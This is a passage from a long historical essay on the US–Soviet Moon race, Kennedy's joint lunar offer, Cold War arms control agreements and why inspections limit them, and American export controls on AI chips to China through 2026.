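The following summer, the British astronomer Bernard Lovell reported that the Soviets had dropped out. He had toured Soviet observatories and spoken with Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences. Keldysh told him that the Academy preferred robots to cosmonauts because nobody knew how to protect a crew from solar radiation, a return trip looked unaffordable, and robots could do the science more cheaply. He also suggested that scientists from many countries might work out together what a human landing would be for. Lovell passed this on to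 Dryden, who suspected a ploy to put the American programme under international scrutiny while revealing nothing about the Soviet one.

When reporters asked Kennedy in July 1963 whether Apollo would continue if the Soviets withdrew, he said it should. He argued that a landing would show a capacity "to dominate space" and that the reports of a withdrawal might prove wrong within a year.

Two months later Kennedy appeared to reverse himself. On 18 September Bundy wrote to him that he had to choose between pressing for cooperation and using the Soviet effort as a spur to the American one. "If we cooperate, the pressure comes off," Bundy wrote, and the White House could argue that America's own crash effort had persuaded the Soviets. That day Kennedy told Webb he was thinking of making an offer, and asked whether Webb could stop people at NASA from undercutting it. The day before, Robert Gilruth,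 the director of NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center, had said publicly that he trembled at the thought of joining two countries' hardware.

On 20 September Kennedy told the UN General Assembly that the possibilities for cooperation included "a joint expedition to the moon". He asked why the first flight there should be a matter of national competition, and why both countries should pay for the same research and construction.

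Kennedy made the offer partly to promote peace. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had just agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and he wanted to build on that. He was also concerned about money and votes. In a recording from 18 September, summarised by the JFK Library, he worried that the space programme had lost its glamour and would be hard to defend in the 1964 election while Congress was cutting its budget. He and Webb agreed to win back support by stressing its military value. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to share the programme, unless Kennedy wanted to be ready for either answer from Khrushchev. Acceptance would make the programme cheaper and the deadline less important, while a refusal would let Kennedy say that he had tried to cooperate.

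The first Soviet reaction was warm. Smith (1963) reported in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko called the speech "very good". After that, the Soviet government made no official comment, and the Soviet press mostly ignored the proposal or treated it as propaganda.

The speech caused more trouble at home. Kennedy had spent two years telling Congress that the country must win, and he could not easily tell it now that winning was optional. Aviation Week's *The U.S.-Russian Moon Landing That Never Happened (1963)* reports that most observers took the speech as a sign that the United States either could not land by 1970 or no longer wanted to pay for a landing. Within three days Kennedy reassured Albert Thomas, the congressman who oversaw NASA's budget, that the hope of cooperation was one more reason to press on with Apollo.

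Congress responded by barring NASA from spending any of that year's funding on a joint landing with another country unless Congress consented. Johnson (1963), in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Independent Offices Appropriation Act*, objected that the clause was unnecessary and might make other countries doubt America's willingness to cooperate. He also admitted that it would have no practical effect that year, since nobody expected a joint landing so soon. The clause still allowed negotiations, but it showed Moscow that an American president might be unable to deliver what he offered. Congress repeated the condition in later budgets.

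Kennedy had meanwhile gone ahead, signing National Security Action Memorandum 271 on 12 November 1963, preserved in the CIA's *Cooperation with the USSR on Outer Space Matters (NSAM No. 271)* (1963). It made Webb responsible for developing a programme of "substantive cooperation" with the Soviet Union, including on lunar landings, with an interim report due by 15 December. This is the best evidence that Kennedy meant the offer, since a secret order to work out technical proposals had no propaganda value. He was assassinated ten days after signing the memorandum.

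### Was Khrushchev coming round?

Khrushchev's public statements about the Moon that autumn were inconsistent. According to Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev no plans to put Soviet astronaut on moon*, he announced in late October that at present "we do not plan flights of cosmonauts to the moon," and he wished the Americans success. Less than two weeks later, he denied that his country had given up its lunar project and said it was the Americans who had claimed that.

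Khrushchev's son Sergei says his father was privately changing his mind by then. Sietzen (1997) reported in *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer* Sergei's claim that his father decided in early November 1963 to accept. In the 2019 interview, The World likewise quotes him as saying that his father "was ready" by 1963.

The story is plausible. Khrushchev disliked the cost of a landing, and a shared one would have been cheaper. He also had less reason to hide his missiles than he had in 1961. But the evidence is one man's memory, first reported in this form more than thirty years later. The published interview also places the second offer in Kennedy's second term, which he did not live to serve. Nothing in the American record shows that Moscow acted on any such decision. Johnson renewed the offer at the UN on 2 December, and late in January 1964 NASA was still waiting for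 an answer.

Even if the two countries had agreed in principle, they would still have been far from a joint landing. NASA's January report, written in response to Kennedy's memorandum, examined about 15 possible projects and found problems with nearly all of them. Launching an American spacecraft on a Soviet rocket would require each side to know the other's designs in detail. The engineer Thomas Turner had suggested in *Life* magazine that an American lander and a Soviet mother ship could launch separately and meet in orbit around the Earth. NASA rejected this because neither country could then reach the Moon alone, and the Soviets could stall the American programme while secretly continuing their own.

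Sharing information had a different problem. If one country was far ahead, it would learn little from an exchange about landing sites or the lunar surface. If the two were close, the same facts might decide who got there first, and neither would want to give them away. The report therefore proposed to build trust in stages:

1. Both countries would carry out what they had already promised under the 1962 agreement.
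2. They would exchange detailed results from past crewed flights, which the Americans could partly check from other sources.
3. They would describe their lunar programmes in outline.
4. They would compare plans more closely and look for work to share or divide.

The second step was a test of good faith. The United States had already published most of its own results, so it would give up almost nothing and Moscow would gain little. NASA admitted the Soviets were unlikely to accept the sequence, and thought the most realistic projects were robotic missions to prepare for a landing. President Johnson endorsed the report in March. The official view in Washington, as the White House aide Charles E. Johnson (1964) put it, was that "the action is now with the Soviet Union".

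If the Soviet Union had said yes in 1963, the two countries would therefore most likely have run separate programmes and shared some data. Even that might have slowed the race, because Congress was already reluctant to pay for Apollo and would have had less reason to fear losing.

### The rival that entered late

In a decree of 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, the Soviet Union committed itself to landing a cosmonaut on the Moon, with a target date of 1967 or 1968. By August 1964, NASA had spent about $8 billion in three years on all its programmes. *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), by the historian Asif Siddiqi, reconstructs the Soviet decision from Russian sources.

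The United States had spent those years racing the Soviet Union to the Moon, though the Soviets had not formally entered the race. By late 1962, according to NASA, there was no solid evidence of a Soviet lunar programme, and Soviet leaders did not believe that the Americans were serious about theirs. But the Soviets were still achieving firsts in orbit, and in 1962 they had approved a giant new rocket, the N1, which might be meant for the Moon. Because they kept their plans secret, Washington could not tell whether they were holding back or hiding a lunar programme. In its 1964 report, NASA judged it safest to assume that the Soviets had not ruled out a landing.

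The Soviet Union entered the race late because Khrushchev resisted it. His son says Khrushchev agreed to a preliminary design only in 1964, under strong pressure. The chief rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, had long wanted to go to the Moon, and by then Apollo was clearly a serious programme. The United States had started Apollo in response to Gagarin's flight, and the Soviet Union was now responding to Apollo. Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, and his successors kept the programme.

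The Soviet Moon programme never caught up. Siddiqi describes it as short of money and split between rival design bureaus, with Korolev responsible for the landing and Vladimir Chelomei for a simpler flight around the Moon. Korolev died in January 1966. To save time and money, his bureau never test-fired the N1 rocket's complete 30-engine first stage on the ground. The rocket failed on its first flight in February 1969. On its second, on 3 July, it fell back and destroyed its launch pad, 17 days before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon.

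### What slowed the race

Congress never guaranteed the money for Apollo. Johnson later wrote that people called Apollo a national commitment, but that he had to win the money "year after year" (quoted in American Spacecraft's *Funding the Project*). The spending rose and fell, as the federal government's historical budget tables show.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending, $ billion | Share of federal spending |
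|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.3 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 2.6 | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 4.2 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5.1 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5.9 | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 5.4 | 3.4% |
| 1968 | 4.7 | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 4.3 | 2.3% |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 1.9% |
| 1975 | 3.3 | 1.0% |

NASA's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing. By 1969 it had fallen by 28 percent, and the agency's share of the federal budget had fallen by almost half. Spending fell partly because NASA had finished building its factories, test stands and launch pads. The Vietnam War and Johnson's social programmes were also competing for money. No agreement with Moscow caused the decline. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 kept nuclear weapons out of orbit but did not limit how fast anyone could go to the Moon.

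Apollo Explorer attributes "substantial cuts" in NASA's 1963 budget to the rumour that the Soviets had left the race, and reports that the administration failed to restore any of the missing $600 million, about a tenth of what Kennedy had requested. Congress was looking for savings anyway, so the rumour cannot explain the whole cut, but the episode suggests that a visible Soviet decision to stay out would have weakened the case for speed. Khrushchev did not want to pay for a race but also did not want to be seen losing one, and he never made his reluctance clear enough to have that effect.

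The Apollo 11 landing slowed the race, which the earlier offers to share the Moon had failed to do. NASA cancelled three of the remaining landings in 1970, and the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972. Two more Soviet N1 rockets failed, in 1971 and 1972, and the Soviet Union suspended the programme in 1974. It had publicly denied being in the race and did not acknowledge its landing programme until 1989.

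Cooperation became easier once the race to the Moon was over. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to a joint flight, and on 17 July 1975 an Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soyuz. Engineers from both countries had designed a common docking system, an idea NASA had dismissed in 1964 as unattractive to either side on security grounds. The crews had trained in each other's countries, and the Americans had visited the Soviet launch site. Relations between the governments had improved, and neither side still risked losing the race by showing the other its equipment. But the flight did not lead to a lasting joint programme. No American spacecraft docked with a Russian one again until 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

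## Cold War limits on weapons, kept and broken

The United States and the Soviet Union did reach binding agreements on weapons while they raced to the Moon. The agreements did not end the arms race, which Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call the most expensive and dangerous in history. The American nuclear programme alone cost at least $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. Still, some of the limits held for decades. Five agreements signed between 1963 and 1972 suggest what rivals manage to restrain and what they leave out.

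### The ban on nuclear tests

In late 1958 Eisenhower and Khrushchev stopped testing nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing. Kennedy came under pressure to respond with a show of strength. According to the Stimson Center, he gave way to his more hawkish advisers and approved high-altitude nuclear tests.

One of these, Starfish Prime, took place about 400 kilometres above the Pacific on 9 July 1962, with the force of 1.4 million tons of TNT. It released electrons that the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a new radiation belt. Scientific American reports that the flux was a hundred times what scientists had predicted. The radiation damaged at least six satellites: four American, Britain's Ariel 1 and the Soviet Union's Kosmos 5. The best known was Telstar, which relayed pictures across the Atlantic.

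A country that tested in space therefore damaged its own equipment, which gave it a reason to stop regardless of what its rival did. Atmospheric tests also harmed the country that ran them, since some of the fallout landed at home. Underground tests did that country much less harm.

Underground tests were also the hardest to detect. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union said that compulsory visits would amount to espionage. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviets offered three inspections a year, while the Americans wanted 20. The Soviets withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban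 Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he could accept inspections, but Moscow would agree to no more than two or three. The Americans came down to seven, and the talks stalled.

In June 1963 Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Negotiators in Moscow then agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, and the negotiators finished in 12 days. Each country relied on its own instruments to check the others, and the United States launched satellites called Vela to watch for radiation from explosions in space.

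The treaty did what its public supporters most wanted, and fallout began to drop towards natural levels, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It did far less to slow the development of weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that an American panel had expected a test ban to hinder that work, and a ban on all tests might have done so. But the treaty still allowed underground tests, so the weapons laboratories moved their testing there, and it increased after 1963, according to EBSCO. The Soviet Union continued testing underground until 1990 and the United States until 1992.

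### Bombs in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 made a voluntary promise from 1963 legally binding. Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon and other celestial bodies, or in outer space "in any other manner". It also bans bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on celestial bodies. But countries may put spy satellites and conventional weapons in orbit and fire nuclear missiles through space on the way to a target. They may also build a weapon designed for orbit, provided they do not station it there.

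Neither superpower wanted the other near its spacecraft, and the treaty gives no right to inspect satellites. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit*, American negotiators had orders to abandon the talks if inspection became a requirement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, warned in 1966 that the country could not verify whether a satellite carried a bomb. Officials conceded that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. They accepted the treaty anyway, because one bomb in orbit would not upset the balance of power. A force large enough to do that would need many launches and much supporting activity, which the United States was confident it could detect.

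The Soviet Union was already developing a weapon that challenged the treaty's wording. According to Buono's *The Province of All Mankind*, the Soviet military successfully tested it two days before the signing. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, called it the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, or FOBS (*News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967). An ordinary intercontinental missile follows an arc that peaks about 800 miles up. The Soviet vehicle entered an orbit only about 100 miles up and, generally before completing one orbit, fired a rocket to bring its payload down. It could pass below the coverage of some American warning radars or approach from the south, and nobody could tell where it would land until about three minutes before impact. But it carried a smaller warhead than the same missile could otherwise deliver, and it was much less accurate.

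McNamara told reporters that the system did not violate the treaty because the Soviets had agreed only to keep warheads out of "full orbit", a phrase the treaty does not contain. Edward Welsh, the executive secretary of the White House's space council, objected the next day that a craft is in orbit as soon as it is high and fast enough to circle the Earth, even if someone brings it down early. He agreed that a test without a warhead was legal, and nobody had evidence that the Soviets had tested with one. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House aide, thought McNamara's distinction unwise. Keeny wrote that the Soviet system could clearly make several orbits and that Washington had not thought through how it would respond if it did. The State Department nevertheless told its embassies that the treaty would have allowed even a live warhead, since it would not have completed an orbit.

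The Space Review attributes this leniency mainly to Washington's need for Soviet help in finishing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mattered far more to it. The Soviet Union deployed FOBS in 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*, and gave it up within twenty years without ever orbiting a warhead.

The ban held, but it may not have prevented much. The United States had considered a similar weapon years earlier and decided that it would add nothing to its existing missiles. The historian Walter McDougall, whom Buono quotes, judged the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space. Another historian, Hal Brands, credits it with creating the atmosphere that made more ambitious agreements possible. Buono's own view falls between these two.

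The treaty did not interrupt the arms race that had produced FOBS. McNamara thought the Soviets had built it because the United States kept a large bomber force, which needed about 15 minutes' warning to get off the ground. FOBS took that warning away, and the Americans were restoring it with a new kind of radar that could detect targets over the horizon. McNamara said that "action leads to reaction" in such planning.

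### A cap on launchers

On 26 May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country's missile defences to two sites, its capital and one missile field, according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*. Such defences had been driving the race in offensive weapons. McNamara had said in 1967 that America's new Poseidon submarine missile was partly a response to the defences the Soviets might build.

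The other agreement, known as SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Launchers are the silos on land and the launch tubes in submarines. Both countries used their own satellites and sensors, called "national technical means", to check compliance, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that each promised not to interfere with the other's. The negotiators capped launchers because satellites could reliably count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves.

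SALT I limited the United States to 1,054 land-based missile silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. TIME's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* gives the limits for submarine missiles as 710 and 950. The Soviet limits were higher because the Soviets had been adding some 200 land-based missiles a year, as FAS's *SALT 1* describes, while the United States had added none since 1967. The agreement capped that growth, and some time after the signing, TIME counted 91 fewer Soviet land-based missiles than the limit allowed.

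Neither agreement limited warheads, and the United States had just learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a separate target, using multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The talks were due to open in the autumn of 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them by a year. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, describes the delay as damaging because the United States successfully tested MIRVs during that year, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. After that, a ban would have required the United States to give up a proven advantage. It would also have been harder to check, since satellites cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

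The table gives the Defense Department's unclassified estimates of strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range weapons. Its secret estimates were probably higher.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| October 1967 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| December 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 |
| January 1978 | 9,000 | over 4,000 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

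In the three years after the signing, the United States added 2,800 warheads, an increase of almost half. The Soviet total nearly tripled between 1975 and 1981. Together the two countries had about 8,200 warheads in mid-1972 and 16,000 in early 1981.

This gap in the agreement initially suited the United States. SALT I limited the launchers that the Soviets were adding fastest but not the technology in which the Americans were ahead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together in the ABM Treaty, and SALT I shows the same mixture of aims. The American advantage did not last, because some Soviet missiles were much larger than American ones and could carry more warheads once Soviet engineers had mastered MIRVs. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) recounts how the United States reacted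 to the Soviet modernisation programme with a massive build-up of its own in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

The ABM Treaty was more effective, as it kept both countries from building nationwide defences for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Soviets did break it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites found the radar in 1983, before it was finished, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989.

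### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, went further on paper than the other four because it bans the development, production and storage of an entire class of weapon. Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, so the convention required little more of the United States. The convention has no inspection system. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

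The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which was supposed to develop medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign scientists could not get close enough to prove otherwise. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

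Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which found that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, even after the discovery. Inspections would have let American experts into Russian laboratories, but they would also have let foreign experts into American ones, and Washington's main concern was to protect its own research on defences against biological weapons.

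### Why rivals refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors may learn too much. A visit to confirm that a base has no forbidden weapons may also reveal how to attack it. They consider the common explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state that intends to comply could prove it by letting inspectors in.

Coe and Vaynman build a model in which one state may arm in secret while another watches. For an agreement to work, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. But it must reveal so little that the watching state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building weapons of its own. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

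A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the first condition. Suppose one side loses 1 point by secretly trying to build a weapon and gains 50 if it succeeds. The agreement is worth 20 points to that side, which loses them if the other side catches the attempt or if the finished weapon appears.

- If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success before the next check, cheating brings an average of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 points. If d is the chance of catching a failed attempt, the average loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9d). Cheating stops paying once d reaches 11 percent.
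- If the chance of success is 30 percent, cheating brings 14 points, and d has to reach 57 percent.

If monitoring that caught more than 30 percent of attempts would also expose vital secrets, the two states could limit the slower weapon but not the faster one. Weapons that are small or look civilian also require closer monitoring. When a state's own satellites and spies can provide enough monitoring, it needs no inspectors and the second condition does not apply.

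As early as 1951, the CIA observed in a report that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but would put more American secrets at risk. Khrushchev likewise feared that a joint Moon programme would expose Soviet weakness.

The test ban mostly fits the theory, since the negotiators banned the explosions that each side could detect from outside and gave up on banning the others. But by 1963 the two governments were arguing over whether to have three inspections a year or seven, and four more visits would probably not have made the Soviet Union much less safe. Kennedy also had to satisfy a suspicious Senate. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition matters only because inspections are risky, since otherwise Moscow could have accepted as many as the most suspicious senator wanted. That may be right about inspections in general, but it does not explain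 why the bargaining stopped at three and seven. The tests that were easiest to detect also did the most harm to the country conducting them, so ease of detection was probably not the only reason for banning them.

A different part of the theory explains the Outer Space Treaty. The United States could not identify a single bomb hidden in orbit, but one bomb offered so little advantage that the treaty could work with poor monitoring.

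Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with a 1964 American proposal to freeze both sides' missiles and bombers. That plan required inspections, which the Soviets rejected and American officials privately did not want either. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the later success. Satellites explain the timing less well than they suggest, because American satellites were already exposing the weakness of the Soviet missile force in 1961. Their appendix also dates SALT I to 1979 instead of 1972, which makes the gap between the proposal and the agreement look almost twice as long as it was. Satellites did improve over those eight years, but so did the Soviet position. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge. By 1972 it had more land-based missiles than the United States, so Moscow could accept limits that better satellites had made it possible to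 check.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest of the five to explain. Governments signed it without any provision for inspections, although the theory implies that no agreement should have been possible without very intrusive ones, because a biological weapons programme is small and looks like ordinary medical research. The theory does correctly predict that such a treaty would not restrain a state that wanted to cheat, and the American decision of 1991 is a clear example of a state putting its own secrets first. But it does not explain why governments sign promises they cannot check. In this case the Americans had little left to give up, and the Soviets could gain credit for signing while their programme continued.

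The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 suggests that negotiators can sometimes make inspections safer. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which came from the same factory. The United States first demanded inspections of any site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. As Coe and Vaynman describe, American engineers instead designed an X-ray device for the factory gate. The missiles' first stages were identical but their second stages differed in size, so inspectors could use the device to tell them apart without opening the container.

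The Soviet position had changed as well. Political leaders under Mikhail Gorbachev decided that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide disorder and incompetence, and that revealing these might embarrass the army but would not help an enemy. How dangerous inspections seem therefore depends partly on who is in power. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, develops this point. It counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states, and argues that such agreements become more likely when political upheaval makes a rival harder to predict. A government that had been sure its enemy would cheat may then think cooperation worth trying, provided the agreement includes close monitoring.

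Across the five agreements, governments found it easier to limit what they could see from outside. Explosions in the atmosphere, large forces in orbit, missile silos and defensive radars were hard to hide, and limits on them largely held. When an agreement capped a number or banned one method, the competition usually moved to something the agreement did not cover, often the quality of the weapons. Designers kept improving their bombs through underground tests, and both countries responded to a cap on launchers by putting more warheads on each missile. The ABM Treaty avoided this problem better than the others because a nationwide defence needs large radars that take years to build, and neither country had a cheap substitute. Coe and Vaynman draw a similar contrast between warships, which are large and look different from civilian ships, and cyber weapons, which are neither large nor easy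 to tell from civilian software. By that standard, the data centres that train AI models should be easier to limit than the models.

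## American chip controls and the argument for staying ahead

A government that doubts its rival will keep an agreement can try to slow that rival without one. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the chips that Chinese AI developers can buy, but has not limited how fast American companies can develop AI. These controls don't require inspectors in China. Like the limits on missile silos, they apply to physical objects that can be counted.

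### Where the controls draw the line

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously aimed to "stay only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, according to JD Supra. The government introduced the first broad chip controls the next month and has revised them repeatedly since.

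| Rule | Main threshold | Effect on chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts chips with processing performance of at least 4,800 and a transfer rate between chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800, with the transfer rate cut to 400 |
| October 2023 | Restricts chips with processing performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the chip packs 5.92 or more into each square millimetre | Nvidia designs the H20, with a performance of about 2,370 |
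| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case licences below a performance of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second | Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800, becomes eligible |
| November 2026 | Requires a licence to supply data centres that give Chinese companies a combined performance above 12 million | Chinese companies can no longer freely rent what they cannot buy |

A chip's processing performance is how many trillion operations it can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, just over the original limit.

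The 2022 restriction applied only to chips that exceeded both thresholds. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, this let Nvidia slow the connections between chips, keep nearly the same performance in practice, and ship hundreds of thousands of the modified chips to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips, known as H800s. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the Commerce Department as saying that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

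The 2023 revision dropped the connection test and added one for performance relative to size, which Rhodium Group calls one of the new rule's two main measures. Without the added test, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones that each passed. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had less processing power but fast memory, which made it good at running trained models. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes this sequence and the government's December 2024 restrictions on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

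The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in August it approved sales on condition that the US government received 15 percent of the proceeds. It also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from Biden's last days in office to ration advanced chips across most of the world, partly to stop China from getting them through other countries.

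### The H200 and the rented chips

Nvidia's H200 chip has almost seven times the processing performance of its H20. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, let Nvidia apply to sell the H200 to China under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment, and total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. Routing the chips through the United States also let the government collect a 25 percent tariff.

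Very few chips moved at first, even though the United States had licensed their export. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 chips each, but China was approving imports one case at a time and most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that these chips were to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them.

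Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China had already been refusing most deliveries. In the same article, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, says Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware.

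The November 2026 rule targets American chips that Chinese developers rent in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's official name for AI, discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, days after Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive.

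Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than 12 million units of processing performance in total. Data centres that share their workload as a single system count as one. The limit equals about 760 H200s, or a little over a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024, so the rule covers far less computing power than a modern training run uses.

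Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts systems that recommend products and videos, and adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. Officials will consider applications case by case, so Washington can still choose which rentals to allow.

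### What the controls have done

The controls' clearest effect is on the number of AI chips China can make. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year, no more than the combined H200 allowances of ByteDance and Tencent. Huawei's production has been growing, and Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its best chips in 2026. But Nvidia has been growing too. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output had 5 percent of the total processing power of Nvidia's, and that the share would fall to 2 percent by 2027.

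Some Chinese-designed chips were also made abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei used other design firms as fronts to have its chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's.

Smuggling has offset part of the shortage, though nobody knows how much. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, put the number of restricted chips in China at 40,000 to 50,000 in 2023. The Center for a New American Security estimated that 140,000 were smuggled in during 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If the estimate of 140,000 is right, smugglers brought in well over half as many chips as Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. That does not prove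 smuggling, because the models may have been trained in rented data centres abroad.

The overseas route may have been larger than direct sales. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year. At the third-quarter rate, H200 sales to China would have come to less than $10 billion.

Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less computing power for training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's chips, while OpenAI could devote huge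 numbers to research. These statements are fairly good evidence, since a company gains little by telling customers that its product is behind because it lacks chips.

China's refusal of the H200 suggests that its developers and its government want different things. The developers want the best chips now, while the government is willing to slow their work for a few years to build a supply that Washington cannot cut off. Part of the present chip shortage is therefore Beijing's choice, although American controls gave it a strong reason to choose this.

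China had already set itself the goal of a world-leading chip industry by 2030 in 2014, so critics oversimplify when they say the controls created the competitor they were meant to prevent. But the controls did give Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have kept buying from Nvidia. Huang favoured the opposite strategy of continuing to sell so that China stayed dependent on American technology. The H200 tested that strategy, and China declined to remain dependent.

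The controls have left China with far less compute, but its models are still only months behind. Whether the controls have succeeded depends on what the United States means to achieve with that lead.

### Why a lead might matter

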